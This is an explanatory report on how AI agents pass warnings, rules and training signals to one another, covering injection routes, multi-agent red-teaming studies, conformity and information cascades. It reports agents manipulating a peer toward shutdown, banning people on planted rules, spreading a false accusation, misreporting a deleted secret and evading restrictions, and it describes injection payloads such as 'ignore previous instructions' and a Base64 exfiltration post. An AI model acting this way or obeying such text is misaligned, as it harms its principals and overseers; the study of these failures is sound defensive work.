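# Sharing alignment information between AI systems: how errors and manipulation spread, and what can be verified

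## What do AI systems tell each other about alignment, and by what routes?

Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend. Alignment information is information about how an AI system should behave or whether it behaves as intended. Most of it still comes from developers, who put it into a model through training and written instructions. But AI systems now also pass it to one another. For example, one coding assistant warns another about a dangerous download, or a model grades the answers its successor will train on.

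Most of the AI systems that tell each other about alignment are agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and files, so that it can act as well as answer. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model, which means the text the model uses to make its prediction. Context is temporary, so many agents also have persistent memory, meaning files or records that they write in one session and read in later ones.

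*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. OpenClaw keeps each agent's persona and operating instructions in plain text files, which it inserts into the context on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, so if it copies in a sentence from another agent, that sentence can become part of its own operating instructions on later turns.

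### The kinds of alignment information

Six kinds matter here, and a single message often mixes several of them.

- Warnings about attacks or unsafe tools. In *Agents of Chaos* an agent named Doug told another, Mira, that a researcher was working through the same sequence with both of them: friendly research talk, then a request to list directories, then a request to move files. Doug called it social engineering, which is manipulation by conversation instead of by breaking software.
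- Lessons from past mistakes. Mira had already moved the file. It replied with a "lesson learned", that a legitimate research contact does not thereby have a legitimate claim to give system-administration orders.
- Rules and values. An outsider planted a link to a "constitution" in one agent's memory, a document that the outsider could go on editing, and the agent then shared the link with a second agent unasked.
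- Reports about other agents. A reviewing agent might write that a coding agent deleted the tests it could not pass.
- Statements about oneself. An agent named Ash reported that it had deleted a secret, while the data remained directly recoverable.
- Training signals, such as labels, rankings, example answers or a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Anthropic has its Claude models write synthetic conversations and rank possible responses, and can use both to train later versions.

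### The routes

The simplest route is a direct message. Doug and Mira talked in a shared chat channel, where each message showed its author and time.

Shared files have no obvious addressee, and people may not recognise them as a channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the means was a message board that an agent set up using filenames inside an internal package manager, a store for software components. Anderson separates two patterns of spread. In one, an idea or behaviour moves from agent to agent. In the other, many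 agents meet the same feature of a shared environment, such as a common code repository, and go wrong together. The second pattern leaves no chain of senders for an investigator to trace.

Another route is the skill, a directory of files that teaches an agent how to do something. Its main file, usually called SKILL.md, is ordinary prose, so installing a skill can be much like reading a message. The software developer Simon Willison described how an agent joins Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The owner sends the agent a link to a skill file, which contains the installation instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found that 532 of the 632 vulnerabilities in a set of malicious skills were in the SKILL.md text, where a scan of executable code alone would miss them.

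Skills are also hard to withdraw. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a malicious skill that passed 1.7 million installations during July 2026. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of being notified, but users and mirror sites had already copied the files, and the framework has no mechanism for recalling or correcting those copies.

Agents can use public sites to reach other agents they have never met. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 361,605 Moltbook posts from 47,379 agents over 23 days for *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They used it to pool answers and techniques for getting round their restrictions. It is harder to establish how much of the traffic on such sites could influence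 what a reader does. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found language that invites action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts, and more cautionary replies under those posts than under others. However, they searched for cue words such as "run", "should" and "how to", which will catch plenty of harmless advice, and they had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction. Evidence from Moltbook also needs extra caution because a security researcher told Fortune (2026) that the spectacle of agents talking was mostly performance and partly faked.

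A message's influence also depends on where it ends up. Dube and colleagues inspected the OpenClaw software and concluded that what an agent posts depends largely on the identity files, stored memory and platform cues in its context at that moment. Agents that seem to learn from each other may only be responding temporarily to text in their context. Even after a post stops influencing one agent, it remains on the site for others to read.

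The last group of routes consists of training data, shared internal states and weights, which can transmit information without putting it into words. In what researchers call subliminal learning, for example, a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even if the output never mentions that trait. Reading messages carefully doesn't help a receiver on these routes, because there is no message to read.

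### Peers and principals

An exchange is peer-to-peer when the sender is a peer, meaning another AI system with no authority over the receiver. A principal, by contrast, is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and whose instructions it should follow.

The constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude draws this line by naming three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. Claude need not follow instructions from other agents in a conversation that are not principals, even if they are courteous and useful. Documents, search results and tool outputs count as inputs, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains orders, Claude should consider the fact that it contains orders when deciding what the user would want.

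In this scheme, an AI's authority depends more on its role than on its identity. When one copy of Claude directs others as an orchestrator, it acts as their operator or user, and their outputs come back to it as inputs. Authority therefore runs only from the orchestrator to its subagents, even though they are copies of the same model. If a subagent sends the orchestrator a warning, the orchestrator has no more obligation to obey it than it would a warning from a peer.

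Agents do not reliably keep to this. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents during the July incident. If that is right, an agent may get its peers to obey just by writing like a supervisor.

### Why a model cannot simply separate orders from information

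Prompt injection means writing text that an agent will treat as an instruction and placing it where the agent will read it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate uses a hidden line in the CV to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

The attack can work because software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the CV and anything a peer has sent into one sequence of tokens, and the same layers of the network process the whole sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes this as the lack of a hard architectural boundary between instructions and data. Developers can reduce the problem by labelling where the CV begins and ends and training the model to follow those labels. But the labels are also tokens,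 and following them is a learned tendency that clever wording may overcome.

Older software had a similar weakness, which developers have largely eliminated. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the user's text is added, so the database never treats that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over to language models because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. It concludes that any firm separation between the two has to come from outside the model. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise expects that nobody may ever fully remove the weakness in language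 models, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do.

Models don't necessarily obey what they read. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as distinct events. A model may well read a planted order and carry on with its task, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Alignment information is harder to filter than CVs. A CV has no legitimate reason to contain instructions, so a filter can reasonably treat any it finds there as suspect, but a peer's warning is supposed to affect what the receiver does. An honest warning about a leaking tool can also have exactly the same wording as one planted to make agents abandon a good tool, in which case the receiver can't tell them apart from the text alone.

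### One message, three checks

Suppose that an agent finds this in a shared channel:

> Tool X leaks passwords. Refuse to use it. Tell the others.

"Tool X leaks passwords" is a factual claim, and its truth doesn't depend on who wrote it. A reader can test it by inspecting the tool's code, watching its network traffic or running it with a dummy password. Dube and colleagues reproduce a real Moltbook post from January 2026 whose author reported that a scan of 286 skills had found one posing as a weather service. The author named the file of secrets the skill read and the web address it sent them to. Another agent had run the scan, so the report was second-hand, but a reader with a copy of the skill could check it. The invented message is harder to check because it leaves out the version, the settings and who saw the leak. Even if it was true last week, an update may since have fixed the leak.

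The rule "refuse to use it" does not follow from the claim that the tool leaks passwords. The tool may leak only the passwords it receives, in which case the agent could run it without any. Or it may make the only backups, and refusing would harm the owner more than the leak. Scanning the tool cannot show whether the agent should refuse. The agent receiving the rule has to compare it with its principal's instructions and interests, and ask when in doubt. After Doug's warning, for example, Mira asked the agents' owner whether it should be more like Doug on file requests. While an agent waits for an answer, a temporary halt may be sensible if stopping does little harm and is easy to undo.

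"Tell the others" is a request to pass the message on. Before doing so, the agent should consider whether the message is true, whether the others use Tool X, and whether the owner would want it writing to them. If the flaw is real and still unfixed, a broadcast may also alert attackers to it. The agent has to choose between forwarding the evidence and forwarding only the conclusion. If it forwards only the conclusion without checking it, the next reader will mistake it for a second witness.

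A digital signature can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it, and attestation can show which software produced it. Neither shows that the message is true, because even an honest, correctly identified sender can be wrong about Tool X.

### The problem as error propagation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, contains an early general statement of the problem. It lists "error propagation" among the risks that arise from networks, and compares it to the game of telephone. The passage covers information that degrades in transit, instructions and goals that become distorted as agents delegate to other agents, and errors that a malicious agent introduces on purpose. All three could affect the message about Tool X. After a few retellings, "leaks passwords" might become "is malware", and "refuse to use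 it" might become "delete it". The warning might also have started with somebody who wanted the tool gone.

In a small experiment on information loss, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone, and answered the questions after each rewrite. The rate of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version, even though nobody intended any harm.

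The test shows that small losses add up when each step works only from the previous version, but the figure is not a good estimate of the error rate of current agents. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, asking for a funny version makes the model more likely to drop details, and the test counts a missing fact the same as a false one.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that one agent's error spreads to a group when the receiving agent accepts the faulty output as valid input and builds on it. Agents that run on the same model are less able to catch the error because they tend to share blind spots. If an agent doubts the warning about Tool X and asks another copy of itself for a second opinion, it may get much the same opinion back.

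## Can sharing warnings and rules make AI systems safer?

Sharing warnings can keep AI agents from falling for the same trick or repeating the same mistake. A trick that fools one agent will often fool others that run on the same model, so an attacker can use it again and again. If the first agent to spot the trick warns the rest, the attacker may get only a few tries. Similarly, an agent that runs a clean-up script and finds that it deletes too many files can warn its peers before they run it. Even a single agent may repeat an old mistake unless it wrote the lesson down, because its context is temporary.

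But a warning helps only if its lesson applies to the next attack and the agents that receive it act on it later. Researchers have better evidence on the first condition than on the second.

### Experiments with pooled lessons

*Membrane* (2026) describes a defence that keeps a memory of attacks, in which each entry covers a strategy rather than the wording of one attempt. To test whether the lessons carry over, its developers built the memory from one jailbreak method (a way of talking a model out of its safety rules), froze it, and then attacked with a different method. The defence's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was 80.8% against the unfamiliar method and 92.8% against the one it had learned from. On agent tasks, the scores were 69.5% and 79.0%, respectively.

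The first few lessons produced most of the improvement. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, seven lessons improved the score by 20%, while a warm-up with eighty examples improved it by 32.6%. A short list of lessons might therefore give other agents much of the protection. *AgentAntibody* (2026) similarly reports that attacks succeeded less often as its memory grew with use, across three benchmarks and four underlying models. These figures show that lessons are worth keeping, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a different agent receives a lesson and has to decide whether to believe it.

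Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025). They simulated a chemical research facility with seven agents, one of them controlled by an attacker. That agent sent malicious prompts, which could spread from agent to agent and cause an explosion. The researchers "vaccinated" the agents by giving each a false memory of having safely refused such a prompt. In a second version, each agent also remembered warning the others. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of the field, the facility avoided an explosion in 76.7% of runs with no defence, 83.3% with the first vaccine and 90.0% with the second.

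The rise from 83.3% to 90.0% is the closest thing here to a measured benefit of telling others, but it is small. All three percentages are exact thirtieths, so if the researchers ran each version thirty times, the difference is only two runs. It is also unclear whether telling others made agents less cooperative. According to the survey, agents accepted about 87% of unusual but harmless requests in every version, which suggests it did not. But Peigné and colleagues report that their defences tended to reduce collaboration, so the survey may be describing only some of their experiments.

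The vaccine was also a false memory, and it made the agents safer only because the people who planted it meant well. *Cowpox* (2025) extends the idea with a cure that spreads by itself. Infected agents pass on a specially crafted sample in place of the malicious one, and the paper proves that this returns every infected agent to normal after enough rounds of chat. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) warns that compromised peers could use such schemes to distribute malicious vaccines. An agent that accepts vaccines without checking them will accept malicious ones too.

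Another approach is to give agents a full shared record of every agent's actions, observations and reasoning. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared this with private memory by giving teams of agents harmful browser, desktop and coding tasks from a malicious user. In some teams an orchestrator relayed all communication, and in others the agents talked directly to each other. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sharing consistently improved safety in only one of the six combinations of task type and team structure. Coding agents that talked directly completed 15.0% of the harmful tasks with the shared record, down from 20.6% with private memory. Sharing made coding agents under an orchestrator less safe, raising their completion rate from 17.5% to 23.8%. The rate also rose for desktop agents that talked directly, from 13.6% to 18.2%,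 but that is only two more tasks out of 44. The other three combinations showed no effect.

The effect of shared memory also depended on the model. On the browser tasks, it raised the rate of completed harmful tasks from 35% to 45% for Llama 70B and from 37% to 41% for Qwen3-VL, but lowered it from 3% to 1% for GPT-5.4. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a shared record can help agents notice a harmful plan, but can also give them the context to finish it. Models already inclined to refuse may benefit more from the help in noticing. These teams pooled everything, not just safety lessons, so the result is mainly evidence against the idea that more visibility by itself improves safety.

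### What live agents did with each other's warnings

The two-week study by Shapira and colleagues is the best record so far of agents warning each other without a script. Four of its agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and shared one server on the chat platform Discord. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. The researchers deliberately did not follow OpenClaw's recommendation to keep untrusted people out of an agent's chat channels.

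These case studies show that failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, which a single example can establish, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt to find one. People also started most of the agents' actions.

The most encouraging case is Doug's warning to Mira about a researcher who wanted files moved. Their owner, Andy, had reminded both agents to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Nobody asked them to compare their work, but Doug saw in Mira's summary that Mira had complied with the same request Doug had refused. After the warning, Mira announced that it would refuse such requests from that researcher in future.

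However, the researchers could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files. If it existed only in the conversation, it would have disappeared with the context, and Mira might have moved the next file just as readily. Anyone reading the chat would still have thought the matter was settled. Shapira and colleagues also ask whether agents should have this much influence over each other's policies, and whether an agent should need its owner's approval before it changes one.

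The day before, a researcher had prompted Doug to teach Mira how to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. Mira reported the problems, Doug suggested another address, and that one worked. Mira could tell immediately whether each piece of advice about downloading worked, but it had no such test for the advice to distrust a researcher.

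In another case, a researcher posing as Andy emailed Doug and Mira. The email said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts and that the agents should stop listening to that person. Both agents correctly dismissed this as manipulation. They confirmed it by asking over Discord whether Andy still controlled the account, but an impostor would also have said yes. One agent called it "good redundancy" that both had caught the trick, but both relied on a single piece of evidence, the reply from an account that the email said had been taken over. If the email had been true, the two agents would have kept obeying the impostor, and each would have been more confident because the other agreed.

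The agent Ash kept a link in its memory to a "constitution", a set of rules for managing the Discord server. An outsider, who was one of the researchers, had persuaded Ash to help write it and later added "holidays" on which special rules applied. Under the rules for one holiday, a security test day, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

When the researcher reminded Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the clause, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Ash sent Flux manipulative emails to try to get Flux to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the researcher had added them to a table of banned members. Ash shared the link with the other agents and explained the document to them. Any agent that saved the link would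 have let the researcher change its rules too, and a single edit could then have changed the behaviour of all of them.

Doug's warning to Mira prompted the researchers to test, after the two weeks were over, whether agents would also pass on a false warning about a person. A researcher posed as Ash's owner and invented an emergency, claiming that a named person was threatening to harm the owner and all Jews. The researcher told Ash to alert all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about it on Moltbook. Ash emailed its full mailing list and others. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but failed only because the site had suspended the account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, people who had received the message were asking the researcher about it.

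In an earlier test, an agent refused to spread a planted message. A researcher asked it to publish what looked like a system update on Moltbook, with part of the text in Base64, an encoding that people cannot read at a glance. The encoded part instructed every agent that read it to send its identifier to an outside email address and to post false reports that the server was about to be wiped. The agent decoded the text, recognised the attempt to extract data and refused. The researcher then tried putting instructions in an image, faking configuration commands and adding tags that claimed special authority. The agent resisted more than 14 variations of the fake tags.

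The two messages differed in ways that probably explain the outcomes. The fake update had hidden text and technical tricks, which models have learned to associate with attacks. The false accusation used plain words, came from someone who appeared to be the owner, and asked for something a worried owner might want.

### Teams in which every agent means well

Agents can also fail to protect people even when nobody is attacking the agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000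 per patient. No program could do both, so the researchers could measure how much safety single agents and teams each gave up.

In each team, a project manager divided up the work and eight coders each built one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's good result on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will do on another.

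Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents, for example, did all of this less often than single agents. Some agents that saw the problem said somebody else should deal with it, argued that it did not need fixing, or just carried on. Across the models, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the recommender they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant, so most of the gap there must have other causes.

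Most attempts to get the agents to look out for each other did not reliably help. Having them review each other's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either. It worked better to name a single coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. Having the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work also worked better.

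The table shows the estimated gain in safety score over the plain team, in percentage points, across five Claude models. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the recommender score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
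| Specification and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The gains from the group chat on sepsis and from the safety lead on the recommender are too uncertain to treat as real. The lead, which helped so much on sepsis, may therefore have had no effect by itself on the recommender. Combining the lead with the specification was the most reliable approach. In a further test, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote proposals for consulting clients, some of whom wanted unethical work. An independent ethics lead alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

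The lead and the specification seem to work differently. Agents in teams with a lead tested the whole program more and tried harder to fix it. The specification did not change how often agents tested, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious about its own part. Caution is an easy way to score well on this task, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case. Some of the specification's gain may simply come from spending more on treatment, although single agents also tended to do this.

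The group chat, where every coder could raise a safety problem with all the others, is the closest of these changes to free exchange between peers. On sepsis, its estimated effect was about half that of giving one coder the job of solving the problem.

### A safety instruction that seemed to backfire

A written rule helped in those teams, but *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that safety instructions can make a group behave worse (iatrogenesis is harm caused by a treatment). Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who has seen offenders learn the language of remorse in therapy without changing what they do. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages with three models. In each one, ten agents played people in a residential facility whose rules became more coercive over 15 turns, from social friction to sexual pressure and punishment. Some or all of the agents had a safety prompt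 with instructions to refuse to take part in harm and to protect the vulnerable.

Fukui scored each group on an index of "collective pathology". When all ten agents had the safety prompt, the index was 1.84 standard deviations lower in English than when none did, but 0.77 standard deviations higher in Japanese. It rose in eight of the 16 languages, including Dutch, French and Arabic, and fell in the other eight.

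The index is a weak measure of harm. It adds the share of remarks containing private thoughts, which the software recognises by brackets or asterisks, to the share containing sexual keywords, then subtracts the share containing protective keywords. An agent that names sexual coercion to object to it could therefore raise the index. When Fukui analysed the components separately, only private thoughts separated the two groups of languages, with agents writing more of them where the prompt supposedly did harm. Fukui reads these thoughts as withdrawal from the group, but they could just as well come from agents working out what to do. A more direct measure suggests that the prompt helped. When the authority figure in the Japanese scenario demanded silence, 52% of agents refused without the safety prompt and 74% refused with it.

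There are other reasons for doubt. Fukui sorted the languages into two groups by whether the index rose or fell in the first stage, so the groups were bound to separate cleanly in that stage. In the later analysis, the rise in the eight "worse" languages as a group was not statistically significant. The Japanese reversal appeared in Llama 3.3 70B but not in GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-Next-80B, and Fukui had not preregistered the study that found it. The safety prompt was in English for every language, so, as Fukui acknowledges, the agents may simply have had trouble following an instruction in one language while talking in another.

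The study gives some reason to think that an instruction's effects can depend on the language and the model, which matters to an agent that wants to pass on a rule that worked for it. It does not establish that safety instructions make groups more harmful. The agents' protective remarks also differed by language. In Japanese, about 89% were appeals to group harmony, such as saying that everyone should support each other, and this share was the same with or without the safety prompt. In English, 41% were, and agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change of procedure.

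All the instructions in these simulations came from the experimenter, so Fukui did not test whether agents can teach each other rules. But in some Japanese groups, the experimenter also told two of the ten agents to address people individually by name. These groups as a whole talked about individuals no more than comparable groups without that instruction, so the habit does not seem to have spread by example.

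### What separated the helpful exchanges from the harmful ones

Doug's warning and Ash's accusation both told others to distrust a particular person, but they differed in what readers could check. Doug listed the steps that the researcher was following, and Mira, who had been through the same steps, could compare them. Ash's contacts received an alarming conclusion from a sender they knew. Ash's own evidence was only a claim from somebody using its owner's name.

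The constitution's author could also change it after Ash had accepted it, so even a careful reading on the first day would not have revealed the holidays added later. If Ash had saved the text instead of the link, the researcher would have had to persuade it again to accept each new clause.

A good warning may still have no effect if no agent is responsible for acting on it. Mira accepted Doug's advice but apparently did not record it, and nobody was responsible for making sure Mira did. Srinivasan and colleagues got their best results by writing down the safety goal and giving one agent the power to enforce it.

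That power is only as safe as the information the agent acts on. The planted list of banned members worked because Ash could remove people from the server. A safety lead that can change any file would be just as useful to an attacker who planted a rule in the specification. The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* had no hostile members, so the paper's results don't show how well a safety lead would handle a false warning.

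## How does an honest mistake become a shared belief?

A group of AI agents can come to share a false belief even when nobody is attacking the group and every agent reports honestly. OpenAI's agents, for example, came to share one about the scorer that judged their work. Here, an agent "believes" a claim if it states the claim and acts on it.

Messages can lose details as agents retell them. Agents can adopt whatever most of the others say. And agents that decide one after another can copy earlier decisions until their own evidence no longer affects what they decide. These processes often occur together, but they have different remedies. A better written record can stop a message from losing details, but it won't stop an agent from reading the record and still siding with the majority.

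### How a message changes as agents retell it

Suppose an agent finds that version 2.1 of Tool X leaks passwords when debug logging is on. A second agent shortens this to "Tool X can leak passwords". A third, which never saw the original, writes "Tool X leaks passwords". Nobody has lied, but the warning now covers versions and settings that nobody tested. Agents can easily drop conditions and doubts because the sentence still reads well without them, and the next reader can't tell that anything is missing.

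A detail that survives each retelling 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. In the experiment with rewritten BuzzFeed articles, correct answers fell about as much as they would if each rewrite lost 6% of the remaining facts.

*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents inevitably lose some information when they communicate in words. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and many different states can produce the same sentence, so a receiver can't recover the sender's exact state from its words. The paper concludes that errors accumulate with every exchange. But it reports no experiment, and its measure adds a squared error for each message, so the total grows with the length of a conversation even if the agents understand each other well. An agent can act on a warning about Tool X without knowing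 the sender's internal state, as long as the text includes the version number.

Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a small experiment in which five agents with different jobs at a simulated company dealt with an outage at an important customer. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" without mentioning the decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent worked from that line and also left out the decision, and the operations agent worked from the engineering agent's version. All five agents received decisive evidence in the fifth round but kept to their earlier accounts. By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause. In the billing system, a clock that should have triggered a credit for the customer ended up stopped.

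A single agent in the same scenario did not drift. The experiment is weak evidence of how often teams drift, because its author tried several scenarios before finding one that went wrong. In discarded attempts where every agent could read the same lasting memo, drift was much harder to produce. This suggests that the trouble came from agents working from each other's summaries. It doesn't explain why they ignored the evidence in the fifth round, when each agent had already written its own account and the other accounts agreed with it.

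### Why agents adopt the majority's view

Conformity is the tendency of an agent to adopt what the majority around it says. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured it in nine models with 100 pairs of opposing opinions, ranging from open versus closed borders to cats versus dogs. Each simulation had 50 agents running on the same model. At each step, the software picked one agent, showed it which opinions the other 49 supported, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt contained no arguments or evidence.

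Two numbers were enough to describe the choices of almost every model on almost every pair. The first, β, is the pull of the majority, and the second, h, is the model's own preference. Let m be the lead of opinion A over opinion B, so that m is 1 when everyone supports A and −1 when everyone supports B. The chance that an agent picks A is then

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the other atoms and with an outside field.

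Under this equation, a group can get stuck on an opinion that its members would not otherwise choose. For example, when β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an evenly split group picks A 69% of the time, but one that sees everybody else supporting B picks A only 4% of the time. Once about 94% of the group supports B, as many agents switch to A as switch back to B, so the group stays where it is. With β = 2, a group can get stuck like this whenever h is between −0.27 and 0.27. If β is 1 or less, it can't get stuck.

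The simulations largely matched the theory. Starting from an even split, agents running on Gemma 3 27B always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 35 of the 50 agents started with "biological sex classification", some runs ended with that view, and when 45 started with it, virtually all runs did. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, agents running on the same model always returned to renewables. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

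De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. Once the number of stubborn agents passed a tipping point, the group switched sides and stayed there after they left. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents were enough to switch a group of 50, but on energy even 225 had no lasting effect. For some opinion pairs, the tipping point was below 10% of the group. The researchers present this as a method of attack, but honest agents that are certain of something false would have the same effect.

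A few stubborn agents that hold a correct view could also bring a group back to it, as long as the other members lean towards that view when the group is evenly split. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the paper's equations imply that it takes about 20 stubborn agents to move a group of 50 from A to B, but only about 3 to bring it back, because the members' own preference for A helps.

These opinion games may not predict what working agents do. "Misaligned" here means only that a group supports an opinion it would not have reached from an even split, and the choice between cats and dogs has no right answer. The agents in these games see only a list of votes, so they can only follow the votes or their own preference, while a working agent can also run the code or ask its owner. De Marzo and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt could change whether a group got stuck on a particular pair of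 opinions.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar limit. It used measurements of a single agent to predict how far posts would spread through a simulated social network. The predictions worked only if the measurements recorded how the agent responded to the number of its contacts who had shared the post. The paper notes that this method would be expected to work for agents that decide only on what they are shown. Agents with tools and lasting memories can also draw on other information.

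### How agents come to ignore their own evidence

Even perfectly rational agents can lead each other into a mistake. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model of how this happens in 1992. They called it an information cascade. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) defines a cascade as occurring when an agent's decision no longer depends on its private signal, the evidence that only this agent has.

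Suppose agents decide in turn whether Tool X is safe, and the tool is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each agent runs its own test, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. It can see what the earlier agents decided but not their test results. Each agent then picks the more likely answer, or tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

1. The first agent has only its own test, so it follows it.
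2. The second agent agrees with the first if its own test gave the same answer. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two agents disagreed, their decisions cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. If they agreed, the third agent goes along with them whatever its own test says. Their two decisions favour the answer by about 3 to 1, which outweighs a contrary test at 7 to 3.
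4. Since the third agent would have made that decision anyway, it gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth therefore copies too, and so does everyone after it.

The chance that the first two agents are both right is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. The chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two. Some pair will eventually agree, so the chance that everyone settles on the wrong answer is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about one in four.

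One agent working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others hardly helps. If eleven agents instead tested the tool separately and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 8% of the time. More voters would reduce the error further, but adding a thousandth agent to a cascade would not. These voting results assume that the agents' errors are independent, which is often untrue of copies of the same model.

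A cascade also looks like much stronger evidence than it is. If ten independent tests agreed, the odds in favour of their answer would be nearly 5,000 to 1. If the first ten agents in this model all make the same decision, the odds are only 3 to 1, because the last eight were copying. An agent that treats the ten decisions as independent will be far too confident.

Better evidence can end a cascade. *Steering the Herd* (2025) uses a version of the model in which some agents have more accurate signals than others, and an agent follows its own signal if that signal is more reliable than the group's belief. The group's belief in the Tool X example is about 75%, so an agent whose test is right 80% of the time would trust its test, and later agents could learn from its decision. *Observational Learning with a Budget* has agents break ties by following their own signal instead of tossing a coin,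 which in this example would cut the chance of a wrong cascade from 25% to 16%. Sharing test results would be better still, since later agents could then count the tests.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for cascades in 168,480 simulated agents running on 13 models. Each agent chose four songs from a list of 48 titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and others saw no counts. For each model, the researchers ran eight separate populations with the counts shown and eight more with the songs also sorted by count.

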